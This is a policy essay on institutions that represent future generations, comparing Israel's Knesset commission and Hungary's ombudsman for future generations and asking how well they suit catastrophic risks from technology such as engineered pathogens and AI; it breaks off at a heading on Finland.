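# Representing future generations in policy on catastrophic and existential risks from technology

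## What representing future generations means, and which risks are at issue

Future generations are people not yet born. Decisions made today will affect their lives or prevent them from being born at all. They cannot vote, sue or lobby, so since the 1990s a handful of countries have created officials and committees to speak for them. Their titles include commissioner, guardian, committee for the future and ombudsman. An ombudsman is ordinarily an independent official who investigates complaints against public bodies and sometimes private ones. Most of these institutions grew out of environmental policy. A newer question is whether similar ones could help govern technologies that might kill a large share of humanity, such as advanced AI or engineered pathogens. Few of the parliaments that created the existing institutions considered this question.

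### The risks

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would kill about a tenth of the world's population or do comparable damage. This threshold comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), and *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) adopts it in comparing institutions in six countries. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent end to civilisation. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population is not existential if the survivors can rebuild.

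The Black Death met the threshold of a tenth of the world's population, killing as many as 200 million people, or roughly 20 per cent, according to ScienceAlert's coverage of the 2016 report. The influenza of 1918 fell short of it, killing between 3 and 5 per cent. Governments therefore have almost no modern experience of catastrophes on the scale they are supposed to prevent.

Jones and colleagues divide the risks by timing. Ongoing risks, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics, could strike in any given year, and specialists understand them fairly well. Emerging risks may be unlikely today but will become much more likely later. They include catastrophic climate change and possible dangers from synthetic biology, geoengineering and AI. The evidence on emerging risks is thinner, and the estimates are less precise.

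The division between the two groups changes over time, though. In a 2016 report quoted by IBTimes UK, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expected massive disruption from AI only "in the longer run", and co-author Sebastian Farquhar said that nobody expected the emerging risks to materialise that year. Those remarks predate the present generation of AI models and are no guide to timing now. Engineered pathogens never fitted the division well, since the same report listed pandemics, natural or engineered, alongside nuclear war among the most likely catastrophes of the following five years.

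### Why governments neglect them

Critics usually accuse governments of short-termism, the tendency to favour near-term results over long-term ones, which political theorists also call presentism. In *Representing Future Generations*, Dennis Thompson (2010) traces it to four features of democracy. First, people prefer the immediate to the distant, and responsive governments act on that preference. Second, under democratic theory, representatives should trust the judgement of those a law will affect, which in practice means people now alive. Third, officials hold power for a limited time, so even well-intentioned ones look for results before they leave. Fourth, older citizens outnumber the young and win a disproportionate share of public money, though this matters less for pandemics than for pensions.

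Limited terms of office discourage prevention most when a risk is small in any one year but recurs every year. Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year. The chance is about 0.4 per cent over a four-year term and about 9.5 per cent over a century. A minister who funds prevention will therefore almost certainly have no visible results by the end of the term, and would almost certainly have escaped blame for not funding it.

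Jones and colleagues identify another problem besides electoral cycles. Reducing these risks benefits the whole world, but the country that acts bears the burden. A state that imposes strict rules on its laboratories protects everyone but receives only a small share of the benefit, so each state has a reason to wait for others to act. Many of the people who would benefit do not exist yet, so they cannot pressure anyone to act.

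These explanations are easy to confuse, but they require different remedies. Simon Caney, in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, distinguishes governments' neglect of the long-term interests of people now living from their neglect of responsibilities to people who will live later. Thompson treats the first as imprudence, which one can correct by showing voters that they themselves will benefit. The second is a moral failure, and that appeal does not work on it because the people who make the sacrifice are not the people who gain from it.

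A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in the next ten years would kill current voters, so much of the case for preventing it does not depend on future generations, and a commissioner for future generations is not obviously the best person to make that case. Counting future generations raises the stakes, above all for extinction, which would prevent every later life. Governments are also tempted to wait for other states to act, and a national representative of future generations could counter this only by pressing the government to negotiate with those states.

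### Speaking for people who cannot choose who speaks

Voters give ordinary representatives their authority and can later dismiss them, but future people can do neither. According to the United Nations University, some states in the negotiations on the 2024 UN Summit of the Future wondered whether anyone could represent people who do not yet exist, and many had trouble telling future generations from youth. Unlike future generations, young people can already march and organise, and will soon be able to vote. The university answers that the representative is a trustee, who raises concerns about long-term effects on behalf of people who cannot, and does not claim to report their opinions.

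Trusteeship for future generations can be a broad or a narrow duty. Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Norwegian politician who chaired the UN commission on environment and development in the 1980s, saw it as a broad one. In a 1992 lecture, available from The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), she argued that since future generations "cannot take care of their own destiny", living people must do it for them. But a trustee with such a broad duty has to know what future people will need, and critics doubt that anyone knows this.

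Thompson considers this doubt and several other reasons for letting future generations look after themselves. One is that people care about their children, who will care about theirs. He replies that this link weakens with each generation, while many policies have their largest effects a century or more away. Another is that later generations will be richer, but he thinks wealth is poor compensation for irreversible damage. He grants that today's poor may have a claim to more aid before rich countries worry about their own descendants' debts, but he denies that this justifies ignoring more distant generations.

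He takes uncertainty more seriously. Nobody can be confident that people in the far future will want national parks, but one can be fairly confident that they will not want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. Their preferences about global catastrophe are even easier to predict. It is harder to know whether a given technology would cause a catastrophe and whether a given rule would prevent it.

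Thompson's own proposal, democratic trusteeship, gives the living a narrower role: they should act as trustees of the democratic process and leave later citizens to decide for themselves what they want. In the modest version, which he adapts from John Locke's rule about taking land from the commons, each generation leaves its successors "enough and as good" control over their collective decisions as it has itself. In the demanding version, each generation gives its successors as much control as it can without reducing its own. In both versions, the trustee needs to know little about future people's tastes and does not have to identify any particular future person. This lets the theory avoid the non-identity problem, the puzzle that a policy that changes who is born seems to harm none of the people born as a result.

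Accountability remains the weak point, and Thompson concedes that no design can remove the problem, because the trustee will be gone by the time the constituents are born. He proposes accountability to a role instead. The office carries a defined duty, and habit and social approval push its holder to perform it. He thinks reserved seats in parliament would not help, because any number of seats is arbitrary and their occupants would still lack a real electorate. He draws instead on the Tribune of the Plebs in the Roman Republic, an officer outside ordinary politics who could veto legislation and whose one mission was to protect the plebeians.

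Extinction would end every capacity for collective decision, so a trustee of the democratic process has an overwhelming reason to prevent it. Thompson does not draw that conclusion himself, and his theory assumes that future citizens will have a democratic state to belong to. He also suggests narrow powers for trustees, who might challenge only political procedures, such as a measure that unduly limits the discretion of later majorities. A trustee with those powers could object to a constitutional amendment but would have no standing to object to a dangerous experiment with a virus. An institution for technological risk would need a wider remit, which would bring back some of the guesswork about future interests.

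### What such an institution can do

Institutions for future generations do some mixture of four jobs: they hear complaints, advise, scrutinise bills, and delay or block decisions.

An ombudsman traditionally handles complaints. A citizen or campaign group reports a harm, and the office investigates and perhaps goes to court. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *The Democratic Case for an Office for Future Generations* (2015) avoids the word "ombudsman" partly because such offices mostly react to what has already gone wrong. That approach suits a polluted river, which inspectors can find and a court can order someone to clean. It works badly for a catastrophe because the complaint would have to come beforehand, from somebody who knows what is happening inside the laboratory or company.

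Advising is less demanding for everyone involved. An office can commission research, open inquiries into matters the government has not thought worth examining, and practise foresight, the organised study of several possible futures to inform present decisions. Officials can ignore the results, though the foundation notes that a law can at least oblige them to reply.

To scrutinise a bill, the office reads the draft law and publishes an opinion on its long-term effects. Thompson would shift this work to the government. In posterity impact statements, ministers would have to justify any harm to the democratic capacities of later citizens, and they would have to defend the justification before an independent authority. Scrutiny of this kind begins only when someone proposes a law, so it can miss a technology developed without one, such as a company's new AI model.

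The strongest powers are those to delay or block decisions. Under Thompson's scheme of "suspensive interventions", trustees could temporarily halt an action of the legislature or executive. But independent judges would review the challenge, and the trustees could not overrule anyone on their own. The foundation also considers a full veto under defined circumstances, and reports that some offices have had an informal veto because they could threaten public criticism.

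The more power the office has, the stronger the objection that an unelected official is obstructing elected ones. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development responds with an argument from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that the only hope of checking covert influence on politicians is to have agencies that elected representatives appoint but cannot dismiss at will. Courts and auditors already work roughly like this. The comparison does more to justify the office's independence than its judgement, because auditors check accounts against a settled standard, and there is none for how much risk the living may impose on future generations. As a partial remedy, the foundation proposes involving randomly chosen citizens in the office's inquiries and decisions.

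### From the Brundtland report to national commissioners

The idea of such an office entered international politics through environmental policy. In 1983 the UN General Assembly set up the World Commission on Environment and Development, chaired by Brundtland. Its 1987 report, *Our Common Future*, spread the term "sustainable development", meaning development that meets present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The report noted that "future generations do not vote; they have no political or financial power". Its chapter on institutions suggested that some countries might appoint a national council, a public representative or an "ombudsman" for present and future generations, to act as an environmental watchdog.

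Besides forests and acid rain, the Brundtland commission considered nuclear war, which it named in the same United Nations report as the gravest danger to the environment. It also warned that new technology might introduce forms of life that could alter the course of evolution. It proposed a Global Risks Assessment Programme to identify threats to the "survival, security, or well-being of all or a majority of people" and publish advice on averting them. Because many of the worst risks were politically sensitive, the commission wanted a network of largely non-governmental scientific bodies to assess them, under a steering group of eminent people. The programme was to be separate from the ombudsman, so current proposals for a commissioner for future generations to take on catastrophic risk combine two of the commission's ideas.

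The idea of a watchdog lasted longer. At the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, Malta proposed a guardian for future generations, but the other states left it out of the final text. In 1997 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations, with no central mechanism to carry it out. A renewed call for a UN guardian failed in 2012. The idea returned in the Secretary-General's *Our Common Agenda* in 2021. According to the United Nations University, member states endorsed a Declaration on Future Generations in 2024 and backed the appointment of a special envoy. National parliaments acted sooner. Finland created its Committee for the Future in 1993, Israel created a commission in 2001, Hungary created a commissioner in 2008, and Wales passed a law on future generations in 2015.

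### Five questions to ask of each institution

The World Future Council, a campaigning body that reviewed these offices, judges them by independence, transparency, legitimacy, access to information, accessibility and authority. Some of these criteria matter more than others for technological catastrophe, and the list omits two important ones, subject matter and geographical reach. Five questions cover the relevant criteria.

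1. Does its mandate cover technology? Jones and colleagues conclude that only Israel's commission had a mandate to consider technological risks, although by their own account Finland's committee must also study what technological development means for society. An official whose statute mentions only the environment has a ready excuse to leave AI alone.

2. Can it get the information? Anyone with a sample bottle can test a river. The facts about an AI model or a pathogen experiment sit inside the organisation that runs it, so the office needs a legal right to see them and staff who can understand them.

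3. What can it compel? It may be able to publish an opinion, require a reply, force an investigation or stop a project, and these are very different things to a minister or a company that would rather carry on.

4. Does its jurisdiction reach the source of the risk? Wales, for instance, holds only the powers that the UK Parliament has devolved to it. Even a sovereign state may have no hold over a developer or laboratory abroad whose mistake would kill its citizens.

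5. Does it last? A risk that recurs every year needs someone watching every year. Jones and colleagues find that these institutions tend to face a challenge to their existence within a few years, usually an election cycle, and that politicians are quickest to reject those that receive too much power too early.

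## Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001 to 2006

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, gave its Commission for Future Generations a remit that explicitly covered science and technology as well as the environment. The commission worked inside the parliament and routinely read draft laws. It lasted for one commissioner's five-year term.

### How the Knesset set it up

The commission began as a private member's bill by Yosef Lapid and several colleagues. Shlomo Shoham was legal adviser to the Constitution, Law and Justice Committee when it took up the bill in July 2000 (Knesset minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 159 מישיבת ועדת החוקה חוק ומשפט*, 2000). Shoham, a judge, later became the only commissioner. The Knesset passed the bill on 19 March 2001 as *חוק הכנסת (תיקון מס' 14), התשס"א-2001* (2001), an amendment to the law on its own procedures.

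A screening committee of six examined the candidates for commissioner. Three were members of the Knesset who chaired other committees, including the one on science and technology, and three were academics. A candidate needed four of the six votes, and the committee had to recommend at least two people. The Speaker then appointed one of them with the approval of the House Committee, which handles the parliament's internal affairs. Candidates needed a degree and five years' professional experience in one of the commission's subjects, and they could not have been active in politics for the previous two years. The term was five years and renewable.

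The commissioner also had a public council, which the law does not mention. The council mattered because the office was small and had a very broad remit. According to the commission's description of itself, the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), the commissioner undertook to bring together scientists, intellectuals, clergy and other public figures to guide the office's policy and agenda. Sub-committees of council members and outside experts would work on particular bills.

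### Technology in the mandate

The commissioner could examine any issue with significant consequences for future generations in twelve areas: the environment, natural resources, science, development, education, health, the economy, demography, planning and building, quality of life, technology, and law. The Constitution, Law and Justice Committee could add other areas.

In the explanatory notes, the bill's sponsors argued that fast technological change makes it hard to foresee what a law will do even a few years ahead. They wanted someone to look out for pollution, harm to pension funds, "the implications of genetic engineering" and the effects of other technological developments. Their one topical example was the Millennium Bug, which people feared would make computers that stored years as two digits fail in 2000. The sponsors thought an earlier examination might have prevented the problem,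 though they conceded that the problem had nothing to do with legislation.

Jones and colleagues call these notes the closest reference to existential risk in any of the institutions they compared, though the notes do not mention catastrophe. Shoham told the House Committee in 2010 that the law did not cover foreign affairs or security at all (Knesset minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת*, 2010). On that reading, he could have examined a bill on civilian genetic engineering but not a biological or nuclear weapons programme.

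### What the commissioner could do to a bill

The Knesset secretariat sent the commissioner every bill. Committees sent him secondary legislation, the detailed regulations made under existing laws, unless it was legally confidential. He chose the items that mattered to future generations. He notified the committees about regulations and the Speaker about bills, and the Speaker informed the chairs of the committees responsible for those bills.

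Each committee chair then had to invite the commissioner to the committee's debates and agree a date with him that left reasonable time to collect data and write an opinion. A summary of his opinion went into the bill's explanatory notes if he gave it before the first reading, or into an annex to the text that the committee sent back for the second and third readings if he gave it later. Members therefore had his view when they voted, but they could ignore it. The commission's flow chart shows that he could also agree changes to the bill in committee, in which case he did not have to submit an opinion.

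Accounts differ on how much power the commissioner had. Jones and colleagues write that he had "an effective veto power" over legislation. An online profile, the NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, attributes a milder phrase, "informal veto power", to the World Future Council. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) describes a power to delay, based on the commissioner's right to enough time to prepare an opinion.

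The law contains no veto, and the commissioner did not control the length of the delay. Section 34(e) lets the committee chair decide what counts as a "reasonable time". The unofficial English translation is unclear on this point because "at his discretion" follows a reference to both the commissioner and the chair, but the Hebrew names the chair. The chair could set an early date, and no clause stopped the Knesset from voting without the commissioner's opinion.

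Shoham's own statements mostly fit this reading. In a passage the foundation quotes, he wrote that a commissioner could cause "uncomfortable delays" but risked antagonising everyone, so he used the power rarely and only behind the scenes. In 2010 he told the House Committee that the office neither bound members nor held up laws, and he offered to give up the clause that had caused the complaint. He was trying to save the post, so he had reason to play down its powers. But Dov Khenin, a member who also wanted to keep the post, likewise pointed out that the Knesset had gone against the commissioner's position before.

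The commission probably had bargaining power rather than the veto some writers describe. A government that wanted to pass a bill quickly might accept a few changes to avoid an argument over dates, and its ministers would not want a critical opinion attached to the bill.

There is similar confusion over whether the commissioner could initiate bills. The commission claimed that he could, and Jones and colleagues repeat the claim, but the functions listed in the Knesset law are limited to opinions, reports and advice. These allowed him to recommend legislation to members but not to initiate it himself.

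### What the commission did

By Shoham's count, the office took up 273 matters in five years, 93 of them bills. It produced 145 opinions and position papers and made 73 recommendations on legislation. He said the office usually asked for changes to a bill and seldom opposed one outright.

The biggest success Shoham claimed concerned Israel Railways. In October 2006 he told the House Committee that, after a fight over 45 billion shekels, the commission had ensured that the railway's assets would pay for its own development (Knesset, *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת*, 2006). He also sat on the steering committee for a mandatory pension law, which followed a crisis over deficits in the pension funds, and he later said that his office had started the move in the Knesset to raise the retirement age. Shoham made these claims to members who were considering whether to abolish his post, and others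 were also working on pensions, so it is hard to know how much he contributed to either result.

There is no sign that the commission ever acted on a technological danger. Its published list of highlights covers the Mediterranean coast, water, air pollution, pollution of the sea, road tunnels and planning reform. The only entry under science and technology is Shoham's support for a national council for civil research and development, which would advise the government on research strategy. This was a measure to promote research, and the entry does not mention the dangers of research. The 273 matters may include something on genetic engineering, but when Shoham defended the office in 2006 and 2010, he relied on examples such as railways, pensions and the state budget. He also admitted that the office had not really dealt with two of its twelve areas, law and one he did not name.

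### Why no successor followed

Shoham's term ended in 2006, and Avigdor Yitzhaki, chairman of the governing coalition, moved to abolish the post before anyone could fill it. He asked the House Committee to waive the usual waiting period for his bill, because a new commissioner would have a statutory term and be difficult to remove. He accepted that the Knesset should consider future generations, but said he wanted a more efficient body to replace the commission.

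Yitzhaki objected to the commission's cost, which he put at 5 million shekels in the next year's Knesset budget, and said he had made little use of its work. Shoham put its budget at 2.3 million shekels, for six posts including his own. David Azoulay, a member for ten years and chair of the Interior Committee, said he had hardly ever used the commission but often used the Knesset's research centre. Shelly Yachimovich thought the rush to repeal a carefully considered law showed why the commission was needed.

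Knesset members had paid the commission little attention for some time. In August 2004, Shoham presented his annual report to the sub-committee responsible for his office. The minutes list the chairman as the only member present (Knesset, *פרוטוקול מס' 3 מישיבת ועדת המשנה לעניין נציב הדורות הבאים לכנסת*, 2004). Shoham conceded in 2006 that he had not always managed to get members to think about his concerns.

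In November 2010, when the post was vacant but still in law, Yariv Levin and Moshe Gafni brought another bill to abolish it. Gafni noted that the Knesset was violating its own law by leaving the post empty, and he proposed repealing the law to end the violation. He complained that members already had to reckon with legal advisers, the State Comptroller (the public auditor) and the Supreme Court, and that a commissioner would restrict elected representatives further.

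Levin, who chaired the meeting, wanted forecasts of a bill's effects but not recommendations, because he thought politicians should decide what to do about those effects. His example was Bedouin settlement in the Negev desert, where the same forecast of land use might please one member and alarm another. He said he could argue with a fellow member as an equal, but not with the oracle of Delphi. A commissioner had personal opinions like anyone else, but his public standing put any member who disagreed with him at a disadvantage. Levin preferred the research centre because it supplied facts and left the judgement to members. Shoham replied that the centre could not replace him because its staff were not allowed to take a position. Nitzan Horowitz, another member, added that the centre worked only on request.

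Levin's objection is serious when people disagree about what they want, as they do over land in the Negev. It has less force against a warning about an engineered pandemic. Hardly anyone wants such a pandemic, and people disagree instead about how likely it is and what prevention is worth. Someone still has to decide how much useful research to give up for a small reduction in risk, and facts alone will not settle that.

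A later study by the research centre, quoted by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, attributes the abolition to cost and to members' feeling that the commission had "received too much authority to interfere in their work". The centre was the commission's rival in these debates, but the minutes support its account. Authority probably mattered more than money, because by 2010 the office was empty and can have cost very little, yet members still wanted to abolish it and argued mainly about its standing. Shoham's further explanation was that the campaign began after a change of prime minister and Speaker, and after the office had supported long-term measures that hurt people with particular interests.

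### The five questions

The commission does best on mandate, at least for civilian technology. Its access to information was good by the standards of environmental policy. The commissioner could demand documents from ministries, local authorities, state enterprises and other bodies that the State Comptroller audits, and Shoham said this power was very influential in environmental matters. But private companies with no connection to the state did not have to answer him. A minister could also withhold anything that might endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety, and hand over only the rest. Details of experiments on a lethal pathogen would easily fall under that exception. Even with the documents, an office of six would have needed outside experts to interpret them. Shoham described the office as a channel for academics to reach the Knesset.

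The commissioner could write a report on any subject within his remit, and the responsible committee had to discuss it. This may have been his most useful power for dealing with technology, because it did not depend on a bill, and a dangerous technology can emerge without one. Shoham could therefore have made a committee discuss genetic engineering whenever he liked, but he had no power to make it act.

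His influence over other countries was weaker still. When he examined the environmental effects of free-trade agreements between Europe and the Mediterranean countries, he recommended asking the European Union for an assessment. He also sought a law requiring Israel's government to assess the effects of such agreements on sustainability before entering them. A commissioner worried about a foreign laboratory could have done much the same, by asking the laboratory's government for information and pressing his own government to set conditions.

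The law protected the commissioner better than it protected the office. The Speaker could dismiss him only for improper conduct, permanent incapacity or a serious criminal conviction, and only with the House Committee's agreement. The law set the commissioner's term at five years but gave the office no end date, contrary to Jones and colleagues' statement that the commission had only a five-year mandate. It called for a successor to be appointed at least thirty days before the term ended, if at all possible, and for a staff member to stand in during any vacancy. But it provided no way to force the Knesset to appoint anyone, so opponents only had to wait for Shoham's term to end.

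Supporters later offered concessions. In a proposal Horowitz described in 2010, the national students' union and an umbrella group of environmental organisations suggested that the office stay out of purely foreign and security matters, and that each new Knesset be able to replace the commissioner. These concessions might have calmed members, but the second would have tied the office to the electoral cycle it was supposed to look beyond. Five members proposed a new commission in the Knesset's *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021* (2021). Their list of subjects included health and science but did not name technology.

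## Hungary's ombudsman for future generations

Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, a post filled from 2008, worked mainly from complaints, whereas Israel's commissioner worked mainly from the text of draft laws. People wrote in about noise, air pollution or planned buildings, and the commissioner's staff investigated the authorities and companies responsible. Jones and colleagues rank the office among the strongest yet created for future generations, but it kept its full powers for less than four years.

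### A lawyer for the right to a healthy environment

Hungarians first discussed an environmental ombudsman in 1989, when the country was writing a new constitution. Engelbrecht and Kuslits (2023), in *Institutions for Future Generations*, base their history on two accounts by Sándor Fülöp, the first ombudsman. In 2000 the campaign group Védegylet drafted a law with help from the jurist László Sólyom. A cross-party bill failed two years later, but in 2007 a political stalemate gave the campaigners an opening, and parliament amended the Ombudsman Act almost unanimously. Members found it harder to agree on who should hold the post, and took four rounds of voting to elect someone. The candidates came from open consultation with environmental experts and campaign groups, without the usual bargaining between parties.

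The law required the commissioner to be a lawyer with expertise in environmental protection or nature conservation. It excluded anyone who had held political office or belonged to a party in the previous four years, and anyone whose job or business created a conflict of interest. The commissioner's main task was to "ensure protection of the fundamental right to a healthy environment", which was then in the constitution. Living citizens already held this right, so the commissioner never had to prove that unborn people have rights, but relying on it also tied the office's work to the environment.

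Fülöp interpreted "environment" to include mining, farming, shipping, transport and cultural heritage. He declined to work on pensions and child-rearing, which he thought too distantly connected to future generations, although the Israeli commissioner claimed work on pensions as one of the office's proudest achievements. Fülöp had about 40 staff, compared with six posts in Israel. Almost half were lawyers, and the others came from fields such as physics, chemistry, biology, medicine and environmental economics.

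### From complaint to outcome

Most complaints concerned urban noise, air pollution and local planning. Complainants first had to exhaust ordinary legal channels. The decision they objected to could be no more than a year old, and the office could not reopen a matter a court had already decided. Fülöp says his staff could get around these conditions when someone badly needed help. They gave priority to conflicts they thought they could resolve and that would otherwise drag on.

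Once the office accepted a case, investigators collected documents from the authorities and private parties involved. They visited the site several times and talked to residents, campaigners and officials. Before publishing a statement, they showed everyone concerned a draft.

The office's biggest success in Fülöp's account concerned a power plant planned for the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site. It looked like a green investment because it would burn plant matter, but delivering the fuel would have sent about 200 trucks a day through the region. Growing energy grass for the plant would also have changed the landscape, and possibly the local microclimate on which the wine depends. Fülöp's investigators discovered that earlier environmental assessments had found no harm because the authorities had let the investors assess the plant and its traffic separately. The officials responsible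 for cultural heritage had not used their powers to stop the project either.

The ombudsman then began administrative and civil proceedings in the regional courts and lost. But by the time the cases ended, the investor had lost its reputation and its financial backers, and the project collapsed. The culture ministry later invited the office to help draft a new law on World Heritage sites. If Fülöp's account is right, publicity and delay stopped the plant despite the court losses. However, he had an obvious interest in claiming the victory, and large power plants also lose their backers for other reasons.

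Jones and colleagues report that the commissioner took over 200 substantive legal cases a year, many of them successful. This is hard to believe of an office with fewer than twenty lawyers, who also had to investigate complaints and comment on bills, so the figure is more likely the number of investigations. According to a German argument for such offices, which Engelbrecht and Kuslits also summarise, the Hungarian ombudsman never used the power to go to court. Fülöp, who was in a better position to know, contradicts this in his account of Tokaj.

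The office's strongest power was to call for a halt to an activity that was damaging the environment, backed by the police and other enforcement bodies. It could also suspend a government decision that would cause serious environmental damage. Fülöp used the power to suspend decisions only once, because he thought it risky and difficult for such a small office. He valued it mainly in negotiations, where the other side knew he had it.

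Some of the office's work went beyond individual complaints. When many people complained about similar small problems, the office advised them on handling the disputes themselves and looked for the common cause. It published long legal analyses of urban noise and air pollution and proposed legislation on both. It also discovered that the government planned to use revenue from selling emission rights under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, to reduce the budget deficit instead of spending it on the environment. Even so, Jones and colleagues think that individual complaints consumed too much of the office's resources.

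### Why the office became a deputy's post

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won a two-thirds majority, and they then wrote a new constitution. It declared that the state must preserve the environment for future generations, but it also demoted the commissioner for future generations. From 2012 a single general ombudsman, the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, replaced Hungary's four separate commissioners. The commissioner for future generations became a deputy with a smaller budget and much weaker powers, and Fülöp resigned.

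Accounts differ on what the deputy can still do. Fülöp called the new post a consultative body with no power to investigate and no resources of its own. A 2018 World Future Council study, also summarised by Engelbrecht and Kuslits, lists powers to start or join investigations, see relevant documents, comment on bills and propose that the general ombudsman go to the Constitutional Court. The study is probably more accurate, since the deputy has continued to examine problems, but it lists no power to halt anything.

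Administrative merger explains part of the change. All four commissioners lost their separate offices, so the reform was not aimed only at Fülöp. But the government could have merged the offices without changing the environmental powers. Saving money explains even less, because removing a legal power to stop a damaging project saves almost nothing.

Fülöp blames resentment among influential business circles, which he says were angered by his successes. He says the drafters of the constitution first meant to abolish the post. Campaign groups, academics and church leaders then put pressure on the government, which kept the deputy as a compromise. Jones and colleagues also think political pressure was likely, because the commissioner had often interfered with private and government interests, but they infer this from the circumstances.

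The wider politics of the time may matter more than any quarrel over a power plant. According to Portfolio's *Valódi függetlenséget ígér a Tisza-kormány a közjogi intézményeknek* (2026), the same government reorganised the public media, the prosecution service, the administration of the courts and the Constitutional Court. Such a government was unlikely to spare an ombudsman who could suspend its decisions, even one with no enemies in business. It first considered abolishing the office, perhaps out of resentment, but settled for less because of the campaign by Fülöp's allies.

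### The office since the 2026 election

The general ombudsman nominates the deputy, and two-thirds of parliament must agree. Gyula Bándi, an environmental lawyer, won his first six-year term in 2017 by 178 votes to 5, according to Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*. Parliament re-elected him in December 2022. Kozma (2022), then general ombudsman, noted when nominating him that the law allows only one re-election. Bándi should therefore leave around the end of 2028.

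The ombudsman for future generations is a deputy who cannot go to the Constitutional Court alone, so he depends heavily on his superior. Two Hungarian rights groups concluded in 2024 that the superior at the time, Ákos Kozma, had in effect abandoned his post, according to Portfolio's *Hungarian MPs elect new Constitutional Court President, Prosecutor General* (2025). Kozma's term ended in September 2025, and Imre Juhász, a former constitutional judge, succeeded him.

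In November 2026 Juhász sent the court two petitions that Bándi had proposed. Portfolio's *Két, még az Orbán-kormány ügyében hozott jogszabály miatt fordult Alkotmánybírósághoz az ombudsman* (2026) notes that they were sent only after Juhász took over, although Bándi had been in office since 2017. One petition challenges rules that allow clear-cutting in forests. The rules began as a 2022 emergency decree, which opposition members took to the court. The court did not rule on the substance for three years, then closed the case because Parliament had turned the decree into a statute and the decree no longer existed. The second petition concerns a decree that gives priority to oil and gas extraction in protected nature areas, even where it would significantly affect strictly protected species. The court has no deadline for deciding either petition.

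By then Hungary had a new government. The Tisza party won a two-thirds majority in April 2026, and its leader, Péter Magyar, became prime minister in May, as the Embassy of Hungary in Abu Dhabi's *Péter Magyar is the Prime Minister of Hungary* (2026) reports. Magyar had promised to remove several senior officials, including the general ombudsman, and gave them until the end of May to resign. Népszava's *Fékek, ellensúlyok és hármas alá* (2026) reports that none of them met the deadline. So when Juhász challenged the old government's laws, he was among the officials the new prime minister had promised to remove. The change of government may have made the petitions easier to file, whatever his own views.

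In late November 2026 Juhász and Bándi were both still in office, and the ombudsman for future generations was still a deputy. That could change. Haász's *Sulyok Tamás eltakarítása, kevesebb kétharmados törvény, 12 éves képviselői ciklus, vármegyétlenítés* (2026) reported in July that work on a new constitution would begin in the autumn. For now Bándi's work remains environmental and largely advisory. Qubit's *A Magyarország kiszáradását megakadályozó vízgazdálkodási paradigmaváltást szorgalmazza a zöld ombudsman* (2026) describes a 50-page analysis of drought that he published in June. He recommended new laws to keep water on the land, including a right to retain water on private property, with rules on compensating the owners.

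### A laboratory with a dangerous virus

Suppose a Hungarian laboratory planned to make a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. If the project needed a permit, a neighbour could have complained about it to the original office within a year, and the office's investigators, some of them trained in biology or medicine, could have asked for the files before the laboratory opened. The Tokaj plant never opened, and neither did a golf course near the village of Páty, whose investor withdrew after the ombudsman's opinion gave local protesters a legal case.

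In both disputes, though, the harm was easy to predict, since the plant would bring trucks and the golf course would replace a green belt. The danger from a laboratory is an accident that will probably not happen in any given year, and experts may disagree about its likelihood by a factor of a hundred. To suspend the permit, the ombudsman would have had to argue that serious damage would follow, when the evidence supported only a small chance of enormous damage. Fülöp believed that trial and error is unacceptable when the future of humanity is at stake, and he cited the precautionary principle, which allows action before the science is certain. That principle might justify a halt, but it does not define how small a chance is acceptable.

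Complaints would be much less useful once the laboratory was running, because neighbours cannot detect a virus as they can traffic noise. The German argument for an ombudsman treats complaints as an early warning system. This is reasonable for noise or air pollution, where many small harms reveal a failing policy before it does much worse. The equivalent in a laboratory would be a torn glove or a failed air filter. Only the staff would know about it, and they might lose their jobs for reporting it. An office that wanted such warnings would have to accept confidential reports from employees and drop the requirement to try every other legal channel first. It would also need to relax the one-year limit, since an old laboratory can begin a new and more dangerous experiment.

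The ombudsman could open an investigation without a complaint. But the office had over 200 cases a year, including complaints from people kept awake by noise, and it would take a determined ombudsman to set these aside to investigate the risk of an accident that may never happen. Even at the height of its powers, the office struggled to get confidential papers on European Union directives from the foreign ministry, and secret files on dangerous pathogens would be harder still to obtain. Publicity, which apparently worked at Tokaj, could backfire if the published details helped someone make a dangerous virus.

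Today's deputy could do less. The 2026 petitions rely on the principle that the state may not weaken environmental protection it has already granted. Bándi might propose a similar petition if the government relaxed its safety rules for laboratories. The argument would not help with a new technology that had never been regulated, because there would be no earlier protection to restore.

Regular inspection suits a laboratory better than a system that relies on complaints, because an inspector can act without one. The new government has promised an independent environmental authority that will continuously inspect major industrial polluters, according to XpatLoop's *Line-Up Finalised for Hungary's New Government* (2026). An inspectorate for laboratories could work the same way, and an ombudsman could check the inspectors. The investigators at Tokaj found their best evidence in the authorities'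 own paperwork, which showed that the authorities had treated the plant and its trucks separately. A safety regulator could make the same mistake by approving a laboratory building without looking at the experiments planned for it. A lawyer with access to the files could catch that mistake without estimating the chance of a pandemic.

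## Committees and foresight units inside government: Finland and Singapore

Israel and Hungary each gave an outsider some power to obstruct elected politicians, who later left the post empty or cut its powers. More modestly, Finland asked members of its parliament to study the future, and Singapore asked civil servants in the Prime Minister's Office to do the same. Neither group can delay a bill or halt a project, and both are still operating.

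### Finland's Committee for the Future

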